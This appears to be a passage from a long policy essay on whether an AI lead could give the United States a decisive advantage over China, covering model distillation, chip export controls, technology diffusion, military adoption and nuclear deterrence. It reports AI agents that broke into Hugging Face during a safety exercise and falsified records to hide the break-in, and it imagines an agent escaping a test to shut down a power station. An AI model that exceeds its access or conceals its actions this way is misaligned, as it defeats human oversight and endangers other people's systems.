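In February 2026, OpenAI warned a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from, and that the employees had written programs to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically. DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, had not replied to Reuters' request for comment by the time it published, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

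Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

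The requests focused on Claude's unusual strengths, such as programming and using other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the grades, so a good grader can be as valuable as good answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

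The copied answers could not have replaced ordinary training, but they could have taught particular skills to a model that already had broad general knowledge. As a rough estimate, if each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many.

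Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Its evidence for this claim is much weaker. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried, not how much their models improved, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for export controls, and its post contains no data that would let outsiders check the claim. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a normal method that laboratories use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

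Google and xAI have made the same accusation as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to written testimony to Congress by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The security association ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation could produce models that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, distilled models are less capable than they look. That would fit CAISI's results, in which Chinese models nearly matched American ones on easy tests and fell far behind on hard ones.

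Distillation would stop working if the leader kept its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

### How much computing power each side has

Chips are a more durable barrier because they can't be downloaded. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, estimates that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent. Segal's 2025 figures, which count computing clusters, were 75 and 15 percent. These figures put the American advantage between five and seven to one.

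Epoch AI has since estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The total American share must be higher, because other American companies, such as xAI, own chips too. But Epoch AI cautions in *Data on AI Chip Owners* that these figures record who owns chips, not who uses them. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American one, those chips still count as American.

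No American company can use the whole American share of the world's compute to train one model. The five owners average about 14 percent of the world's compute each, and they use much of it to serve customers. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' 10 percent for a single project, it could come close to matching one of them. The United States could also pool its chips, but it would have to take them from companies that are making money with them.

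### What the United States lets China buy

The December 2025 decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China became a formal rule the following month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the government would refuse such sales with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from accessing them over the internet.

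The rule applied only to buyers in China. The bureau still presumed that it would refuse applications from Chinese companies' data centres abroad, and its guidance in May confirmed that these needed licences, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain. But Chinese companies could still rent chips or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. The rental trade also worried investigators, because Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

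On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres that use American chips. American chip suppliers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that would give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that this is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

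The limit is low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model on rented chips in one place. If 750 H200s ran for three months at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A large training run might need 5 × 10²⁶, more than 200 times as many. The limit also covers linked data centres, so a company that rented chips in 200 data centres to get around it would have to train one model across unlinked sites, which would be very hard. Running a finished model across unlinked sites would be much easier.

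Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, so the new rule can't have affected the Chinese models of 2026. The January rule also seems to have changed little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The sales that Amodei compared to arming North Korea had hardly begun. Bessent said this was because China wanted to build up its own chip industry. If so, China was accepting a shortage now to depend less on the United States later.

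### Whether China can make enough chips itself

The shortage could last for years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory should then become less scarce, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, because export controls deny China the machines it needs to make denser chips.

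The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result even on assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (twice the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

Production is also slow. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor. TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

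Huawei isn't China's only source of AI chips, and the smuggled chips that Epoch AI describes would be worth about a quarter of Huawei's expected annual revenue from AI chips. China's chip makers could also improve faster than expected. But these estimates agree well enough that China is unlikely to match American computing power before 2030 unless the United States sells it the chips. If a takeoff happened within the next few years, China would probably have far fewer chips than the United States.

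### Why catching up gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same AI result with less computing, which weakens the protection that chip controls give a lead. A result that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵ in two years if efficiency improved threefold a year (5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 9), or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ if it improved sixfold a year (5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 36).

This lets a follower with fewer chips reach any level after a delay. The next table shows how long a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would take to reach the leader's present level if it learned of every efficiency improvement.

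| | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute doesn't grow | 21 months | 13 months |
| Follower's compute triples every year | 11 months | 8 months |

The actual Chinese lag of four to eight months is shorter than most of these delays. Distillation may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that American companies split their chips among competing models and a very large number of customers, so Chinese companies' disadvantage in training any one model is smaller than seven to one.

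The table also implies that if export controls stopped the follower's compute from growing, they would add roughly five to ten months to its delay. That could double the present American lead, and the extra time would matter most if the takeoff were short.

The leader benefits from better efficiency too. If efficiency triples every year and neither side adds chips, both can do nine times as much after two years, and the ratio between them is still seven to one. The leader can also run more copies of whatever it builds. If each copy of a model needs ten chips, a follower with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 copies and a leader with 700,000 can run 70,000. Those copies could do AI research, so a follower that has matched last year's best model might still be falling further behind.

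Falling costs therefore help a follower most when it needs only a fixed level of ability. For example, a state can find the flaws in its own power grid with a model that matches last year's best, however good the leader's models have become. But to defend the grid against the leader's newest hacking system, it may need a system that is nearly as good.

The calculation also assumes that new methods spread. Today they mostly do, through papers, former employees and open-weight models. If the leader kept its discoveries secret during an intelligence explosion, the follower would have to make them itself with a seventh of the chips, and its delay could be much longer than the table shows.

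### What companies choose to sell

AI spreads mostly because companies want to sell it abroad. They need the revenue from foreign customers to pay for data centres, so, as Davidson argued, stopping most of these sales would take a deliberate effort by the government.

Companies hold back some abilities they consider dangerous. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their strongest hacking capabilities for safety, but this also protects a lead. MiniMax needed only a day to start copying a new Claude model, so for a rival that depends on distillation, a model's release date matters more than the date its training finishes. If a company keeps an ability private for three months, such a rival gets it about three months later.

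Such restrictions also affect allies. German and Japanese hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so their governments have good reason to ask for access to the restricted models so they can find flaws in it. Granting access would make the allies safer, but more people would then be able to use the models, and a foreign spy could steal a password from any of them. Refusing would encourage the allies to use Chinese open-weight models, which they can run without anyone's permission.

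Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their training in 2026 after safety incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in one incident, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified records to try to hide it. A pause shortens the leader's lead only if its rivals keep training. Even then, a two-week pause would use up only about 7 percent of a seven-month lead.

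A pause would be harder to accept during an intelligence explosion. At ten times the present pace, a company that stopped for two weeks would give up as much progress as it now makes in 20 weeks. Developers would lose more by stopping to check their AI as it became more dangerous, unless their rivals stopped too.

### What the talks with China have produced

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

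The channel can't do much yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give much away.

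Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI was, by Bessent's account, an agreement that AI should never start a major military action without human involvement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a less specific account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Nine days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in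 mid-December.

Neither agreement restricts how fast a country may develop AI, so neither affects the American lead. The United States announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign ministry complained that the rule broke understandings between the two countries. After the meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and shut down a Chinese power station, China would have only hours to decide whether the United States had attacked it, and a quick, believable explanation through the channel might convince China that the shutdown was an accident.

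## How quickly economies and armed forces put AI to use

A state that builds the best AI and stops its rivals from copying it still has to put that AI to use. People who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity think this will take decades. Those who expect a decisive lead think a state could get what it needs from AI much sooner.

### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies and 166 countries, found that countries adopted major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, later extended this research to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and found an average of 41 years. Countries have generally adopted newer technologies much faster than older ones.

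These figures count the years until a technology arrives in a country. They exclude delays after arrival, such as the 40 years American factories took to reorganise around electric motors. A country can also adopt a technology early and then use very little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore measures arrival and intensity of use separately. It plots how much each country used a technology over time, relative to the size of its economy. A country's curve starts later if the technology arrived late, and the whole curve is lower if the country uses the technology less.

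They found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. The estimates by Fink and colleagues show a similar pattern for most technologies.

| Technology | Invented | Average years to reach a country | Intensity of use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spinning | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
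| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Fink and colleagues take the high figures for mobile networks as a sign that developing economies are starting to catch up in their use of digital technology. But their 4G figures include everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. For the internet and personal computers, where the data are closer to actual use, developing economies are still at or below half the level of advanced ones.

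The lags also depend on the starting date. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years because Fink and colleagues count from the first silicon solar cell in 1954, when solar power was far too expensive for most purposes. AI's lag would be ten years longer if measured from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 than if measured from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

A company can offer a new AI model in most countries on the day it launches, but countries differ in how much they use AI, and history suggests that these differences last. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year, so a gap takes about 17 years to halve. Gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones, but even at that rate they would last much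 longer than an AI lead of months.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in when technologies reached countries and how intensively countries used them can account for about three-quarters of this increase. In their model, late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and less intensive use in the twentieth.

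This supports the view that the best adopters gain the most, but the gains take generations to appear. The comparison is also mainly between rich and poor countries, so it is weaker evidence about the United States and China, which both have large industries and many engineers.

### How much people and firms use AI now

Estimates of the share of U.S. firms using AI range from about a fifth to two-fifths, depending on which firms are counted. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent said yes.

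Older figures from this survey are not comparable with newer ones because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve 2026), which left out much office work. Even by that narrower measure, AI use rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, as Allen reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. If nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 100 employees does, only 10 percent of firms use it, but that firm employs 53 percent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a special Census survey, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. In another survey, cited by Allen, about 41 percent of individuals reported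 using generative AI for work. This figure may be higher partly because employees use AI without their managers knowing.

Most firms that use AI still use it narrowly, and few seem to have reorganised their work around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Even in information, professional services and finance, where use is highest, only 50 to 60 percent of very large firms had adopted AI.

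A worker who gets more done with AI doesn't necessarily make the firm more productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI greatly increased programmers' coding activity but led to a much smaller increase in software releases. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120. If AI triples the number of changes to 300, the team can still release only 120, which is 20 percent more than before. The firm gains even less if customers don't want the extra features.

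Pruet and colleagues describe a similar gap between what AI can produce and what it has changed. By their rough estimate, the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They think this output has not yet transformed national power because either AI isn't capable enough or people haven't found the right ways to use it. Better models would help at once if the problem is capability, but might not help for years if the problem is how people use them.

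In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI, up from 17.8 percent in the first, according to Microsoft figures reported by the news agency EFE in *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar en el* (2026). The share was 28.8 percent in the richer "global North" and 16.2 percent in the South, and the gap was widening. This looks like the start of the pattern Comin and Mestieri found, in which a technology arrives everywhere but rich countries use it more.

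The share of working-age Americans using AI rose from 31.3 to 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). That was faster growth than the world's, but the United States stayed in 21st place, which MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) called a stall. South Korea gained the most, 3.5 points in three months, so a country can still change its position quickly.

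Anthropic has also found that use of its Claude models across countries largely follows income per person. That finding is weak evidence about China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude.

### Whether China uses AI more than the United States

A much smaller share of people appear to use AI in China (15.4 percent) than in the United States (26.3 percent), according to an earlier Microsoft report cited in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The estimate for China is less certain because Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of the country, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

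The China Internet Network Information Center, a government agency, gives a far higher figure for China than Microsoft does. It estimated from a survey that 515 million people, or 36.5 percent of the whole population, were using generative AI in June 2025. This estimate isn't clearly better than Microsoft's, because it doesn't draw on usage data and the government has an interest in a high number. The two estimates are too far apart to show which country has the higher rate of use.

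China probably has more AI users in total than the United States on either estimate. It has about 970 million people of working age, so a rate of 15.4 percent would mean about 150 million users. The American rate of 26.3 percent would mean about 58 million. Total numbers matter for some purposes, such as how many engineers gain experience with AI, but the rate of use is a better guide to productivity.

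The Chinese government is trying to speed up the adoption of AI. In August 2025 its State Council set targets under the "AI Plus" programme for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The United States has no comparable national target. China's targets show that it takes adoption seriously, but they don't show how much it will gain, because a factory can help meet them by buying an AI system that its workers hardly use, and local officials have reason to report success.

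China has a clearer lead in factory automation. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of those installed worldwide and over eight times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little or no advanced AI, but a country with many of them also has the technicians, suppliers and production lines that smarter robots would need.

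In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl expects the United States and China to lead in different areas, with the United States ahead in the most advanced AI services and China gaining ground in applying AI to machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks the best Chinese models are already almost as good as American ones for routine work such as translation, summaries and simple code. If so, a Chinese firm loses little by using a Chinese model for such work, and its success depends mainly on how well it uses the model.

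Researchers do not yet have good evidence of which country gets better results from AI. To get it, they would have to compare similar Chinese and American firms before and after adoption, and measure what the firms produced rather than whether they used AI. Ding's view that the United States is better at spreading software could be right even if China meets all its targets.

### Why some armed forces adopt faster than others

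In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the force has to reorganise to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Civilian demand can lower the cost to armed forces, because companies pay for much of the development. Reorganisation is hardest for old, successful organisations with a fixed idea of their job, because it threatens the people who rose by doing that job well.

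If an innovation is expensive but needs little reorganisation, rich states adopt it and usually strengthen their position. If it is cheap but needs a lot of reorganisation, newer or more flexible forces can overtake established ones. Few states manage to adopt an innovation that is expensive and also needs a lot of reorganisation, but those that do may gain a great deal.

Horowitz's *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* uses the aircraft carrier as its main example. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and used carriers mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had to fight across the Pacific, treated the carrier as a mobile airfield. The United States reorganised its navy around carriers in the Second World War, and Britain fell behind in using them.

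Horowitz thinks the United States could now be in Britain's position, as the leading military power with the most to lose from a disruptive change. But the strongest country can still change, and the US Navy had to give up much of its own attachment to battleships for the United States to overtake Britain.

The effect of AI depends on what an armed force uses it for. The table applies the theory to four uses, with rough judgements of the cost and disruption of each.

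| Use of AI | Cost | Reorganisation | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for office work | Low | Little | Spreads widely and changes the balance little |
| Software that detects missile launches | High, since it needs satellites and radar | Little | Helps states that already have the sensors |
| Swarms of cheap drones in place of crewed fighters | Low per aircraft | A great deal | Newer forces may gain on established ones |
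| AI that helps command a whole battle | High, since it has few civilian equivalents | Probably a great deal | A few states may gain a large advantage |

Office chatbots spread as the theory predicts. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. It could move quickly because Google had already built the model and office workers could keep their jobs and ranks. Horowitz expects most military uses to be in areas such as logistics and personnel. Such uses can matter a lot in a long war, though rivals can copy them fairly easily.

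The United States has also used AI in combat operations. Segal writes that Anthropic's Claude was supporting American operations in Iran while the Pentagon was declaring the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An armed force can therefore use a commercial model in a war without reorganizing first, though this example doesn't show that the model changed the result.

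The dispute also shows that an armed force relying on a commercial model depends on a company that may object to how the model is used, a problem Horowitz's theory doesn't emphasise. Segal thinks China has an advantage here, because the Communist Party sets the strategy and its policy of "military-civil fusion" directs civilian technology to the armed forces. That could speed up their access to AI, but it wouldn't necessarily make Chinese generals more willing to let software change how they command.

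Ukraine has had stronger reasons to change. On 1 June 2025 its security service attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. The service said that some of the drones used AI to stay on their planned routes when they lost contact with their operators. A much weaker state used cheap drones to destroy very expensive aircraft, which is the kind of result the theory predicts when an innovation is cheap and needs new ways of fighting.

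AI was only a small part of this operation, which didn't end the war. President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months from the start of planning. Ukraine had to hide the drones, move them thousands of kilometres and get its people out. Better AI might have improved the drones, but the trucks would still have needed time to cross Russia.

### Whether a few targets would be enough

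Slow adoption in the economy might not matter if a state could gain a decisive advantage by using AI for a few purposes, such as weapons research or hacking. The Manhattan Project employed only about 130,000 people at its peak, roughly 0.2 percent of the American labour force.

The project still needed an advanced industrial economy to supply its electricity, chemical plants and precision equipment, but that economy already existed. Similarly, a state that leads in AI today would already have factories and laboratories that its AI could use at once. A state can therefore sometimes gain military power from AI before spreading it through its whole economy, and arguments for slow diffusion that assume otherwise are wrong. It is harder to determine how much new equipment a particular use of AI requires.

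Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have reached the level that planners might otherwise expect around 2130, about 50 years after the planned retirement of the missile submarines the United States is now building. The example does not depend on how many law firms or hospitals use AI.

A state would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. If each one could watch 1,000 square kilometres, covering an area the size of Europe would take about 10,000 sensors. At 1,000 a month, that would take ten months once the factory was ready, which is longer than the usual estimates of the American lead in AI. The state would also have to test the sensors and train crews to act on what they detected. A lead of several years might be enough, but seven months probably wouldn't be.

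Hacking is the best case for the view that a few targets are enough, because it needs no new factories. But besides finding a flaw in a rival's software, the attacker has to know which systems the rival depends on most, and may need access to networks with no internet connection. The rival can then disconnect machines, restore them or use older equipment. Hacking would be decisive only if the damage lasted long enough for the attacker to achieve something by other means.

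Using AI widely matters more in a long war. An army that loses thousands of vehicles and drones a month depends on factories, repair shops and transport, and gains if AI makes them more efficient. Intelligence analysts with AI might find 300 targets a day, but an army with only 120 missiles can hit at most 120 of them. To hit the rest, it needs more missiles, and producing them faster would require changes in civilian industry.

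Horowitz's argument that being first brings little advantage is about AI systems built for particular tasks. He accepts that a very general AI, one that could write other algorithms and work in many fields, would give its owner a substantial advantage. Such an AI might also do some of the work of adoption. It couldn't make officers accept a reorganisation, though the prospect of defeat might persuade them to.

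The share of firms that use AI can't settle this disagreement, because a state could have an excellent AI weapons programme whether that share was 20 or 80 percent. It would help more to know how long armed forces take to turn a new model into a measurable gain in capability. The slow view would be supported if forces with the newest models performed no better in exercises or wars than similar forces with models a year older, or if new designs still waited years for testing and production.

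The other view would gain support if a small unit used a new model to disable a well-defended military network and kept it disabled for weeks despite repairs, or if a major weapon went from an AI design to use in large numbers within a year. Neither the operations in Iran nor Ukraine's attack on the bombers comes close to either result. Governments would try to keep a new hacking ability secret, so outsiders are more likely to notice a change in weapons production, which needs factories, suppliers and test ranges.

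## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A state could gain a large lead in AI, keep it and put it to military use, and still face a rival that can destroy its cities. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose population is about 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself, provided that some of its weapons would survive a first strike.

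Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. So outgrowing a nuclear-armed rival would not be enough to control it.

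A nuclear arsenal doesn't protect everything a state values, however. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the United States' survival. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea if China won the AI race. They conclude that the loser of the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. AI could therefore shift a great deal of influence between states without giving any of them a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

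To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the leading state would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they could launch, block the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight. It would probably need to do all three at once, because each could stop weapons the others missed. It would also have to consider other nuclear rivals. If the United States disarmed China, Russia would still have its arsenal and good reason to think it would be disarmed next.

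### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in an enormous ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and they are so quiet that submarines have sometimes collided. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellites scanning for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow a submarine.

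The defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. These measures don't always work. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But according to Winter-Levy, it never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible.

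Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals for these trucks much faster than human analysts can. The attacker would bombard the area where each truck might be, so it needs a recent sighting. A truck that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 30 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite loses sight of it, which leaves an area of about 2,800 square kilometres to bombard. After five minutes, the area is only about 80 square kilometres. Trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes them easier to find than these figures suggest.

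If the defender's missile trucks drive twice as fast, the area an attacker must search is four times as large. The defender can also hide the trucks in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites used to track them. Most of these measures need no advanced AI, so a state far behind in AI could still use them.

The attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon at once, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose the rival has 50 hidden submarines and missile trucks, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all 50 (0.99⁵⁰). If the chance of destroying each one is 95 percent, the chance of destroying all 50 falls to about 8 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent,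 since one unknown flaw in the tracking system could let many weapons escape together.

### Stopping the order to launch

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a rival's nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack on such a network would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though even a short delay could help the attacker destroy more launchers.

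Defenders can keep the most important systems off the internet and use several networks that run different software. Fearon suggests adding paper tables of random codes, which a hacker can't read remotely. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country.

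The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed (Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to consider such "dead hand" systems if they fear that AI could kill their leaders or cut their communications.

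Automated nuclear retaliation systems make a surprise attack less attractive, but they also make an accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. With a fully automatic system, nobody would have been there to make that decision. Horowitz thinks states are less likely to take such risks with AI if they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. A state leading in AI could therefore endanger itself by making its rivals doubt this, even if it never attacked.

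### Intercepting the missiles that remain

An attacker that failed to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons could try to shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. Missile defences have less than half an hour to detect, track and hit warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict the warheads' paths and help tell them from decoys. The other side can respond with more decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors, and can disguise its missile tests so that AI learns the wrong patterns. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

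Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles to a coastal city. A state could also smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

AI might still weaken deterrence without removing it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, suggested that a country might decide differently if it expected five weapons to hit it instead of 300. Many academics reply that five would be catastrophic enough to deter any sane government. The US government, however, has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. If AI reduced the expected loss that much, American leaders might take greater risks in a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese leaders who knew this might back down sooner.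 That would give the United States a serious advantage, though far from the power to dictate to China.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon's main argument concerns the complexity of a disarming strike, which requires thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work together correctly the first time. Air traffic control is also complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can find and fix its faults. Nobody can rehearse a first strike on a rival's actual forces. AI could simulate one, but the simulation would depend on what the attacker knew about its rival's most secret systems. Leaders would have no good way to tell whether the AI's estimate of the chance of success was accurate.

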